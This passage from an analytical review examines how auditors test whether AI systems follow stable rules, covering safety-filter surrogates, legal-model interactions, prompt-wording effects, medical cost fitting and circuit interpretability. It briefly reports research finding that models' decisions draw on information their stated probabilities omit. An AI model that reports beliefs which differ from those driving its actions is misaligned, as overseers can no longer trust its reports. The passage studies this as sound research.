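Gajcin and colleagues applied GloVE to two filters, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, on seven sets of test texts. They compared it with GELPE, a method described in *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024). GELPE also starts by finding the words that mattered for individual decisions, but it then fits a decision tree to those words instead of turning them into concepts.

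The table gives two measures of fidelity, with GloVE's figure first and GELPE's second. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the rules and the filter agree. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts labeled "harmful" by the rules that the filter also labels "harmful", and recall is the share of texts labeled "harmful" by the filter that the rules also label "harmful".

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, accuracy | Granite Guardian, F1 | Llama Guard, accuracy | Llama Guard, F1 |
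|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 / 0.34 | 1.0 / 0.15 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.35 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
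| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.08 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE beats GELPE on six datasets and ties with it on BeaverTails, on both measures. The researchers overlook this tie when they state that GloVE was more faithful across all datasets. For Llama Guard, GELPE has the higher accuracy on five datasets, GloVE leads only on SafeRLHF, and the two tie again on BeaverTails.

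In the second tie, if F1 treats "harmful" as the positive label, accuracy and F1 together imply that GELPE's rules and Llama Guard each flagged only about 3% of the BeaverTails texts, while GloVE's rules flagged about 32%. GELPE's rules reached the same accuracy by labelling almost everything harmless, much like the surrogate that rejects every loan applicant.

A trivial surrogate would do well on some of the other datasets too. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a surrogate that labels everything harmful should agree with a competent filter almost every time. Without FactReasoner, the method produced rules that agreed with Granite Guardian on 0% of SimpleSafetyTests. Most likely the filter flagged practically every request and the rules flagged none, in which case the rule "always harmful" would have scored close to 100%.

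Small differences in the table deserve little weight. GloVE's accuracy for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod is 0.83 here but 0.74 in the experiment that tested FactReasoner. The F1 figures for SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench also can't come from the same predictions as the accuracies beside them. On SimpleSafetyTests, the rules agree with the filter on 95% of texts, which limits F1 to at most 0.974, but the reported F1 is 0.99. The discrepancy for HarmBench is smaller.

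### What agreement leaves open

Even a reliable fidelity score of 71% wouldn't show which rule Granite Guardian follows on BeaverTails. GELPE's list of words and GloVE's list of concepts both reach 71%, but they could disagree on up to 58% of the dataset if their mistakes fall on different texts. Higher fidelity lowers that limit, but two rules could still disagree on texts unlike those in the sample. RuleSHAP and RuleFit also had almost equal fidelity, and Sovrano could tell which was better at finding the rule only because he had planted it.

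Changing the texts better tests whether a surrogate has captured the filter's rule, and some of Gajcin and colleagues' results can be used for this. They surrounded 100 texts from each of several datasets with unrelated content. On OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy against the human labels fell by 29 percentage points, while that of the GloVE rules rose by 4. The researchers count this as robustness, which it would be if the rules were meant to replace the filter, but the rules became a worse explanation of the filter. The two started with nearly the same accuracy, so they must have ended about 32 points apart. If the 100 texts were typical, the rules and the filter can have agreed on at most 68% of the altered texts, compared with 83% of the originals.

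Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rules. They recruited 18 people from their own organisation, showed them either GloVE's or GELPE's explanations, and asked them to predict a filter's verdict on ten prompts from XSTest. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the groups were the same size, the difference between them was about two predictions out of 90. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful, but the researchers concede that people struggled to understand them. If people can't apply a rule, it is hardly short enough to state usefully, even if a program can apply it.

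### AND and OR interactions in a legal case

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, study single cases instead of summarising many verdicts. They choose ten phrases in a description of a crime and mask them in every possible combination, which makes 1,024 versions. For each version they record a score *v*(*T*), where *T* is the set of phrases left visible. The score measures the model's confidence in a charge, such as assault, as the log odds that the model will produce that word. If the model produces the charge in several pieces of text, they add up the scores for the pieces.

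An AND interaction is a contribution to the score that appears only when every phrase in a set *S* is visible. Its size is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*|−|*T*|) *v*(*T*), summed over all *T* ⊆ *S*.

Each subset gets a plus sign if it leaves out an even number of the phrases in *S*, and a minus sign otherwise. One of the researchers' examples is a sentence in which Andy threatens Bob and takes his smartphone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for robbery is 2 when "took" and "smartphone" are both masked or only one is visible, and 5 when both are visible. The interaction of the pair is 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3, and each phrase alone has an interaction of 2 − 2 = 0, so the formula assigns the whole increase to the pair. If the phrases had separately added 1 and 2 to the score, the interaction of the pair would have been 5 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 0.

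An OR interaction contributes to the score when at least one phrase in the set is visible. If either phrase were enough to raise the score from 2 to 5, a single OR interaction of 3 would describe this, while AND interactions would need three terms, 3 for each phrase and −3 for the pair. Chen and colleagues therefore split every score into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of all the interactions.

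The interactions add up to exactly the model's score on each of the 1,024 versions. The researchers treat this as a partial guarantee that the interactions can stand for patterns the model uses, but their proof is purely algebraic and would work equally well for 1,024 random numbers. Ten phrases give 2,048 possible AND and OR terms to fit only 1,024 scores, so the scores can't determine the terms uniquely, just as fourteen cases couldn't determine Kort's 26 weights.

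The small size of most terms is more informative. Chen and colleagues found that only about 0.5% had a substantial effect, a pattern that random numbers would not normally produce. But the small terms can still add up. In a case about a punch, the 50 largest terms averaged 0.078 in size and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005, for totals of about 4 and 10. Many of the small terms may cancel out in any one version of the text, but a list of the largest leaves out most of the total strength.

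### What the lawyers judged irrelevant

Chen and colleagues studied two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. They drew 100 cases from each of five datasets, two in English and three in Chinese. Two lawyers with more than ten years' experience picked the ten phrases in each case. Then 16 legal experts and volunteers, including three people who had been criminal trial judges for over eight years, voted on whether each phrase was relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases mostly described what someone other than the defendant had done.

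The researchers counted an AND interaction as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. They divided the strength of each OR interaction equally among its phrases and counted the relevant phrases' share as reliable. By this measure, more than half of the interaction strength was unreliable, even though the models often predicted the right charge.

In the main example, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly identified Andy's crime as assault. Some of its largest interactions made legal sense, such as 0.47 for "slightly injured" and 0.33 for "bit". But "with a shovel" contributed 0.93 and "death" −1.04, although both phrases concern Bob. Unreliable interactions made up 58.5% of SaulLM's total interaction strength, compared with 55.5% for BAI-Law on the same case.

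The unreliable share ranged from about 13% to 70% in the individual cases that Chen and colleagues describe. These percentages are not estimates for ordinary court files, because the legal experts chose simple, undisputed cases. For the individual examples, the researchers also shortened the descriptions, kept only cases that the model had judged correctly, and sometimes added emotional words or occupations to see whether the model would use them.

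The measure itself can be ambiguous, as a constructed example with two phrases shows. "Bit" is relevant and "death" is forbidden.

| Visible phrases | Score for assault |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "Death" only | −1 |
| "Bit" only | 2 |
| Both | 2 |

AND interactions of 2 for "bit", −1 for "death" and 1 for the pair reproduce these scores. An AND interaction of 3 for "bit" and an OR interaction of −1 for the pair fit just as well. The sizes add up to 4 in both descriptions, so choosing the smallest total can't settle which is right. The reliable share is 50% in the first description and 87.5% in the second, where half of the OR interaction counts as reliable. Neither description captures the simple fact that masking "death" makes no difference to this model's score once "bit" is visible.

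### Masked phrases and unnatural inputs

A text with most of its important phrases masked is unlike anything a court would send to a model. This matters most for interactions of a single phrase. Leaving aside the split into AND and OR parts, the figure of −1.04 for "death" compares a text where only that phrase of the ten is visible with one where all ten are masked. A careful reader who could see that somebody had died, but not what Andy had done, might also think assault less likely. The annotators judged "death" irrelevant to Andy's charge, but they were judging the complete text.

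Chen and colleagues reply that masking is standard practice in explaining models, and that LIME and methods based on Shapley values also use it. They also avoid leaving gaps in the sentence by replacing the embeddings of masked phrases with constant values. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a piece of text. They trained the constant values to produce as few large interactions as possible.

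This answers the worry about broken grammar, but the model's training may not have included such embeddings. Part of the sparsity may also come from the choice of mask. The mathematical argument for sparsity assumes, among other things, that the model still works on masked texts and that its confidence doesn't fall sharply. The researchers made sure that masking all ten phrases would substantially change the judgment, but the model may still combine the phrases differently in a half-masked text than in a complete one.

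Replacing a phrase with another ordinary phrase avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues did this with the victim's occupation in a case where two men rob somebody at knifepoint. SaulLM gave the charge as robbery when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but answered "Not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. BAI-Law answered robbery for all five. SaulLM's results are direct evidence, obtained without masking or decomposition, that the victim's occupation can change its answer. They come from a single case, though, so they don't show how often this happens or whether SaulLM has a general rule about legal professions.

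Despite the reversal, the reliable share barely changed between the judge and volunteer versions. It was 81.4% for one and 84.0% for the other. The interaction between the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" was among those that changed most, falling from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. It counted as reliable in both versions because "belongings" was a relevant phrase and the annotators had marked the occupation as irrelevant, not forbidden.

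## Language-model judgments that may follow no rule

The legally irrelevant interactions that Chen and colleagues found could belong to a stable rule, even if a lawyer would not accept it. A model's verdicts may also change with details that nobody would put in a rule, such as whether a question ends in "yes or no" or "no or yes". Four recent studies measured this kind of inconsistency in insurance, consumer complaints, moral judgments and medicine. Only the medical study tried to recover a hidden rule, but the figures from the others also indicate how much of the models' behavior such a rule could explain.

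### Insurance claims and nine ways of asking

US judges often interpret a contract by asking how ordinary people would understand its words, and one federal judge, Kevin Newsom, has asked language models such questions. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' answers are stable. The study used 138 invented insurance claims, each with a definition from a policy and a description of a loss. Fifteen models, GPT-4 and 14 with public weights, were asked whether the policy covered each loss.

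The researchers put every claim to every model in nine wordings, keeping the facts the same. Some wordings asked directly whether the loss was covered, some asked whether it was *not* covered, some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and two offered options A and B. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of claim and model, the nine answers included both verdicts.

The models produced nine unanimous results in 2,070, about as many as coin tosses would. Nine tosses all land the same way once in 256 attempts, which would give about eight. Random sampling played no part in the verdicts, however, because each verdict was whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gave the higher probability as its first word.

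The individual models also differ from coin flips, in opposite directions. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 claims, while coin flips would do so for about 25. Its verdict on each claim seems to have been fairly stable, changing on one or two wordings. Its probabilities changed most when it was asked whether it disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, a question the researchers concede is hard for people too.

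The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, with a billion parameters, split five to four across the nine wordings on 129 claims. Coin flips would produce that split on about 68. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain answers this inconsistent, so the model was probably following a rule. For example, if it said "yes" to every question and always chose option A, it would find the loss covered under five wordings and not covered under the other four, whatever the claim. Other fixed habits would produce the same split.

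The results for Llama's 70-billion-parameter models show such habits more directly. The base model was trained only to predict text, while the tuned model was also trained to follow instructions.

| Question | Base model: claims found covered | Tuned model: claims found covered |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 20% | 43% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 67% | 1% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 67% | 93% |
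| Options, with "covered" as A | 83% | 32% |
| Options, with "covered" as B | 4% | 34% |

For at least nine in ten claims, the tuned model answered "no" both when asked whether it agreed and when asked whether it disagreed. The base model usually picked option A, regardless of its content. Both patterns are easy to describe, but they are unrelated to insurance.

The published percentages for all nine wordings show how much such habits explain. From the wording alone, one could predict 79% of the base model's verdicts and 74% of the tuned model's. A rule based only on the facts of the claim has to give the same verdict for all nine wordings, so it could match at most 67% and 71%. For these two models, the wording alone therefore predicts the verdicts better than any rule about the claims could. For GPT-4, a rule about the claims could match up to 82%.

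Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 people, about 30 of whom had judged each claim in an earlier study. GPT-4 came closest under the plain yes-or-no wording, where its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the loss was covered. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 52%, and no other model exceeded 27%. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83% of claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The people were asked in only one way, so their answers don't show how consistent they would have been across the nine.

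One claim on which GPT-4 and people disagreed involves a conjunctive rule. A sculptor's policy covered damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the loss, but only 17% of people did. GPT-4 may have ignored the requirement that the liquid be water, or it may have answered only the part about an "internal source", which the question singled out. Testing GPT-4 on the same claim with water in the tub would help show which.

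These results apply to older models. None of the 15 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering, according to *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study.

### One complaint in 36 styles

The way people write also gives clues about who they are, and a model might respond to those clues. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) looked for this effect in decisions about complaints to US financial companies. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, each a combination of age, education, social status and place of residence. Three systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each gave one answer, while Jev gave a probability for each remedy.

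The systems gave slightly more generous remedies when the writing style suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status person. No two groups differed by more than half a percentage point in how often they received money. Priest could explain most of GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps with measured properties of the text, mainly vocabulary, grammar, politeness and other aspects of delivery. An auditor could therefore recover the influence of apparent background, but it would help very little in predicting the outcome of a particular complaint.

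Priest also divided up the variation in the probability of money that Jev gave to different versions of the same complaint.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Which model wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| The individual rewrite, possibly including style effects specific to one rewriting model | 39% |
| Order of the options and random noise | 12% |

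A more direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. Priest measured the distance between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the same text twice gave an average distance of 0.021. Two rewrites in the same style were 0.091 apart, and two in different styles were 0.092 apart. Rewording the complaint alone therefore accounted for almost all the difference between styles.

Priest calls a decision arbitrary to the extent that it changes with things that should not matter, such as rewording, the order of the options or a second run. To measure this, he reports how often two versions of a complaint led to different decisions about money. This happened in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. He doesn't measure it by adding up the shares in the table, because the 39% may include some effects of style.

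Because the models rarely awarded money, their decisions on two versions of the same text would often have matched by chance. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for 8.6% of the texts and GPT-5-mini for 11.4%. If they had awarded it at random at those rates, their decisions on two versions would have differed 15.7% and 20.2% of the time, respectively. The actual rates of disagreement were about a quarter and a third of those, so the content of the complaint decided most cases. When Priest edited 200 complaints to add a documented bank error and a loss, GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often than when he edited them to put the customer at fault.

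The disagreement was also concentrated in a minority of complaints. GPT-4o-mini made the same decision about money on all 36 versions of 85.4% of complaints. For the rest, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about a quarter of the time. This looks like a rule about the facts that gives inconsistent results in borderline cases.

An arbitrary decision in Priest's sense can still follow a rule. The 47% in the table is systematic, because changing the rewriting model moved Jev's probabilities for all 36 versions of a complaint together. The two models' rewrites must have differed in some property that nobody has identified. It could be length, or how certain the writer sounds.

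A disagreement could also come from a rewrite that changed a fact. Two other language models checked a sample of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites for material changes. One flagged 3.3% of them and the other 11.7%, though they seldom flagged the same ones. Changed facts can't explain most of GPT-4o-mini's disagreements, since two versions still disagreed 94% as often after Priest removed the flagged rewrites. For Jev the figure was 92%, but the margin of error was wide enough that changed facts could still have a large effect.

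Rewriting every complaint in one plain style removed most of GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps but did not make its individual decisions detectably more stable. This would be expected if most of the instability came from wording in general, because a standardised complaint is also a rewrite.

### A formula that models had accepted

An auditor can avoid searching for a hidden rule by giving the model a rule and checking whether the model follows it. Xiwei Chen did this in *Entropy Jurisprudence* with a simple formula for harm, E = H × R. The product behaves somewhat like a conjunctive rule, since E is small whenever either factor is close to zero. In the main study, six models judged four borderline cases over 720 trials in total.

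Chen found three patterns. Qwen3 followed the formula reliably, which could lead it to a harmful conclusion. Gemma3 ignored the values and returned a guilty verdict in 97.5% of trials. Llama3 was sensitive to context and reconciled the formula with the case by making up numbers far outside the scale, including one of 328. All six models scored 50% on a conventional measure of accuracy, so their verdicts alone did not show which ones followed the formula.

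Gemma3 failed to follow the stated formula, but a shorter rule, "always guilty", predicts nearly all its verdicts. An auditor who measured only how often Gemma3 followed the formula might have concluded that it had no rule.

Another 2,400 trials tested cases in the middle of the scale, where R is 1.0, along with different prompts and answer formats. The middle cases were the hardest. Qwen3's values for R matched the expected ones in only 20.3% of these trials and Gemma3's in 71.2%, with the other models in between.

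The difficulty may lie in choosing R for middle cases, which lack the strong cues found at either end of the scale. A model that rounds towards an end will get these cases wrong. Arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason, because multiplying by 1 leaves H unchanged. The results for the two models fit this explanation. Qwen3 applied the formula reliably in the main study but was the worst at choosing R, while Gemma3 was the best at choosing R but ignored it in its verdicts. A model can therefore apply a rule faithfully and still seem to the auditor to break it, especially in borderline cases, because its feature values differ from the auditor's.

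How often the models followed the formula also depended on the prompt, and changing the wording altered the rate by up to 72.5 percentage points. Llama3 followed the formula in 82.5% of trials when it had to answer in numbered steps, but in only 22.5% when the prompt asked for an explicit chain of thought. An auditor who tried only one of these formats could have concluded either that Llama3 usually follows the formula or that it usually doesn't.

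### Costs inferred from diagnoses

Doctors may treat a patient who is probably healthy because missing an illness would be worse than treating one that isn't there. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this kind of trade-off from the decisions of GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They gave the models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying.

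For each case, they asked a model for the probability *p* that the patient was ill. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose illness, diagnose no illness, or defer the decision. They assumed that the model chose the option with the lowest expected loss. Diagnosing illness has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm. Diagnosing no illness has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from a missed illness, and deferring has a fixed loss.

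Suppose a false alarm has a cost of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, and the model states a probability *p* of illness. Diagnosing no illness has the lowest expected cost when 4*p* is below 0.5, which means *p* is below 12.5%. Diagnosing illness has the lowest expected cost when 1 − *p* is below 0.5, which means *p* is above 50%. Between 12.5% and 50%, the model should defer. The cost function therefore amounts to a decision rule with two cut-offs on one feature, the stated probability.

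Real choices won't follow the cut-offs perfectly, so Yamin and colleagues used a logit model, in which actions with a lower expected cost are more likely but not certain. The probability of an action with expected cost *C* is proportional to exp(−*C*). They chose the three costs that made the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, such as a missed illness being four times as bad as a false alarm.

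The table shows how often the action that minimized a cost function matched the model's actual decision. The self-reported costs are those a model gave when asked about the medical problem in general.

| Model | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own *p* in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
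| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs described the decisions better than the models' own reports did, though only slightly for Llama. The study's formulas use the same cases to estimate the costs and to calculate the match, but this probably inflates the figures only a little because there are so few costs to fit. A bigger concern is that the models almost always deferred in some of the medical problems, so the trivial rule "always defer" would match most of those decisions without any cost function.

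Yamin and colleagues also predicted the effects of changing the prompt, which is a harder test. When they told the models to use particular costs, the predicted reductions in losses from bad decisions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. They then supplied accurate probabilities instead, and predicted the benefit by keeping the fitted costs and replacing only the beliefs. The correlation was −0.26, so the fitted rule did not predict the effect of the new prompt.

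The failure seems to come from including a probability in the prompt. The models deferred less when they saw one, even when it was only their own estimate from another conversation. Re-estimating the costs from the new decisions raised the two correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but this used the same decisions the costs were meant to explain. The cost function describes the models fairly well under one prompt, but an auditor who wants to use it under another has to treat the prompt as a feature.

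### When stated beliefs and choices conflict

Llama's decisions differed from its fitted rule in 38.7% of cases. It may have chosen partly at random, its costs may have varied from patient to patient, or its decisions may have depended little on the probabilities it stated.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use two tests of the last possibility, neither of which assumes how bad each kind of error is. The first checks whether the model's decisions carry information about the illness that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model states 30% for 200 patients. If half of those it diagnoses as ill are actually ill, compared with a fifth of the others, its decisions must draw on information missing from the 30%. The second test checks whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose illness as its stated probability rises.

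The researchers found that the models' decisions contained extra information about the illness, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Such a discrepancy shows that the stated probability can't be the belief behind the decisions, even if the decision-maker is only roughly rational. The decisions could still follow a hidden rule. For example, a model might diagnose illness whenever the temperature is above 39°C and produce its probability in some unrelated way.

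Finding no conflict doesn't establish much either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random and stating random probabilities would pass the first test, because neither its choices nor its statements would contain any information about the patient.

### What a consistency test can establish

Economists have long tested whether a set of choices could have come from someone with stable goals. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes applying these tests to language models. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to rain and 60% to no rain. If it bet on those probabilities, it would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for another that returns a dollar if it doesn't, losing 20 cents either way. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities avoid every such guaranteed loss if and only if they fit some probability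 distribution.

A similar theorem by Sydney Afriat covers spending. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost less, and on another day buys B when A would have cost less, no stable preference for having more goods can explain both choices. If the shopper's choices contain no such contradiction, even through a chain of several baskets, some stable preference explains them all. An auditor can check for contradictions without knowing the right answers, and if there are none, no further test of the same data can show the choices to be irrational in this sense.

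Andrews stresses that this guarantees only that some objective exists. Many different objectives can fit the same choices, and the one the model follows may be terrible. A pass also means little if the model had few chances to fail. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 in one spending experiment, but it had only two goods to choose between and a limited number of budgets. The right-to-counsel cases had the same weakness, since a court that tossed coins would probably have produced no contradictions.

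Neither result shows whether a model follows a short rule, because a model can pass with preferences too complicated for anyone to write down or fail while following a very simple rule. Andrews would count conflicting answers to paraphrases as violations, so the large tuned Llama would fail for saying that it neither agreed nor disagreed. Yet an observer could have predicted both answers in almost every case.

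### Separating a rule from a lucky fit

A sceptic can object that an auditor with enough features will find a rule in anything. Yamin and colleagues give an extreme example in their paper on beliefs. If the value of an action may depend on every detail of a case, we can assign 1 to whatever the model did and 0 to everything else, so that any behaviour maximises value. They avoid this problem by letting the value depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill.

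Short rules can also fit by accident if there are many to choose from. Suppose a model decides ten cases at random, with either verdict equally likely, and an auditor has recorded 1,000 irrelevant features, each with an independent 50% chance of being present in any case. The chance that a given feature matches all ten verdicts, or reverses all ten, is 1 in 512. On average, about two of the 1,000 features will do this, and there is an 86% chance that at least one will. Such a feature would make a convincing one-condition rule but would predict only about half of new verdicts correctly.

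The opposite argument is that a model that seems erratic is following a rule about language, which determines how its judgments change with wording. The Llama results support this for some models. But the argument becomes as empty as the sceptic's example if the rule has a separate clause for every wording of every claim.

An auditor can separate the two by predicting fresh cases with a rule of limited length, as Hauser and colleagues did for shoppers. Before looking at the verdicts, the auditor fixes the list of features, including any features of the wording, and the maximum number of conditions. The auditor then finds the best rule on one set of cases and checks whether that rule, unchanged, beats a trivial rule on another set.

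Testing a rule on fresh cases takes far fewer cases. Suppose the auditor wants at most a 5% chance that a useless rule scores 10 percentage points above its true accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 fresh cases are enough for one rule chosen in advance. If the auditor instead tested the rule on the cases used to choose it from the 9,921 short rules in the loan audit, the same guarantee would take about 610 cases.

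Which data count as fresh depends on the hypothesis. New insurance claims in the same nine wordings would test whether Llama's habits apply to other claims, and they very probably do, since the nine percentages summarise 1,242 verdicts. A tenth wording is a harder test because the list of nine doesn't cover it. A rule such as "answer no to any question about agreeing or disagreeing" would predict Llama's answers to the new wording, and could turn out to be wrong.

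Priest tested part of his explanation in this way. He registered twelve predictions about which styles would receive more generous remedies and tested them once on the 1,000 new complaints. Nine held, so the effect of the writer's style is real, though tiny. The larger effect of the rewriting model hasn't been tested this way. That would require a proposed feature, such as length, and rewrites by a third model. Yamin and colleagues' costs failed when probabilities appeared in the prompt. Chen's four main cases are too few to test a rule on new ones.

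The auditor also needs to know the best score that any rule could reach, which depends on the noise rate. If that limit is 90%, a short rule that scores 88% captures nearly all that a rule could. If the best short rule found scores 65%, and always giving the same verdict scores 61%, the rule captures very little. The auditor can then conclude that no rule of that length over the recorded features explains the judgments well, provided that the search covered every such rule. A longer rule might still explain them, as might a short rule that uses an unrecorded feature.

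## Several mechanisms for one rule inside a network

Hoffman described a gap between prediction and mechanism in human judges. In a network, this gap is easiest to see with exclusive-or, the two-feature parity rule, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose a lender's program flags a joint application as incomplete when exactly one of the two applicants, Ann and Ben, has signed it. The counting version of the program checks whether there is at least one signature and whether there are two, and flags the application if there is at least one but not two. The who-signed version checks whether only Ann has signed and whether only Ben has, and flags the application if either is true.

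| Who has signed | At least one? | Both? | Only Ann? | Only Ben? | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ann | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ann and Ben | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Testing more applications can't distinguish the two versions, because these four cases are all there are. But the versions would break in different ways. If the check for two signatures got stuck on "no", the counting version would start flagging complete applications. If the check for "only Ann" got stuck on "no", the who-signed version would miss applications that only Ann had signed. The difference matters to anyone who plans to edit or retrain the system.

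### From a circuit to an algorithm

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on exclusive-or and asked how many explanations of the network's behaviour would pass the usual tests. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own.

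They first searched for circuits and then tried to work out what each one computed. To test a circuit, they deleted every unit and connection outside it and ran what was left. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's. They found 85 circuits with zero error.

An interpretation of a circuit gives each unit a logical meaning, such as "both inputs are true", and a cut-off that separates true from false activations. It is consistent if translating a layer's activations into true and false and then applying the logic always gives the same result as letting the network compute the next layer's activations and translating those. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

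One unit can have several meanings because its activation can take more than two levels. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another network of the same size. Their cut-offs imply that one unit in its first layer is most active when neither input is true, less active when one is, and least active when both are. High activation therefore means "neither" if the cut-off is 0.321 and "not both" if it is −0.003. The other unit in that layer can also be read in both ways, so the units can swap meanings and the interpretation still works. Each unit seems to track the number of true inputs, and there may be no fact about which of the two statements it represents.

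### From an algorithm to its location

The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that could carry out its steps. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that any claim that a network implements an algorithm depends on an alignment. The alignment assigns a group of units to each step and translates their activations into the step's values. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the network and the algorithm must also behave alike in counterfactual conditions.

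Researchers test this with interchange interventions. In the counting version, an application with no signatures gets "no" for both "at least one?" and "both?". If we replace the first answer with the "yes" from an application that both people signed, the program flags the unsigned application. We then make the equivalent change in the network by copying the activations of the chosen units from the run with two signatures into the run with none. If the network also flags the application, it passes this test. In the who-signed version, both checks give "no" for both applications, so swapping either answer changes nothing. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that always give the same outputs as each other.

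The score for a step is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Two yes-or-no inputs give only 16 combinations of a base application and a source application for each step. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the first network, and both reached a perfect score. The researchers found 159 perfect mappings in all, excluding any that reduced to another.

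Some of this variety is superficial. In the more fully described network, four of the 56 formulas for exclusive-or aligned perfectly, but all four rely on the same two facts, whether at least one input is true and whether both are. Two of the formulas use the same units and differ only in which level of activation counts as true. The other two add a redundant step. The who-signed version is not one of the four. So the test rejected most of the candidates for this network, and the algorithms that passed are similar. It did not show where the steps happen, since either of two units could serve as "at least one".

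As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations also rose, from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Changing the training conditions only partly reduced the ambiguity. Networks trained on up to four logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each function, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Training on noisy inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

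### What "the model uses this rule" can mean

These results affect the claim about mechanism, one of the three claims an audit may make. The statement "The model flags applications with exactly one signature" describes outputs and is true of both versions. Saying "The model counts the signatures" also rules out the who-signed version, so it requires evidence from inside the network. Even with that evidence, the auditor should say which algorithms the tests compared and what kind of mapping they allowed.

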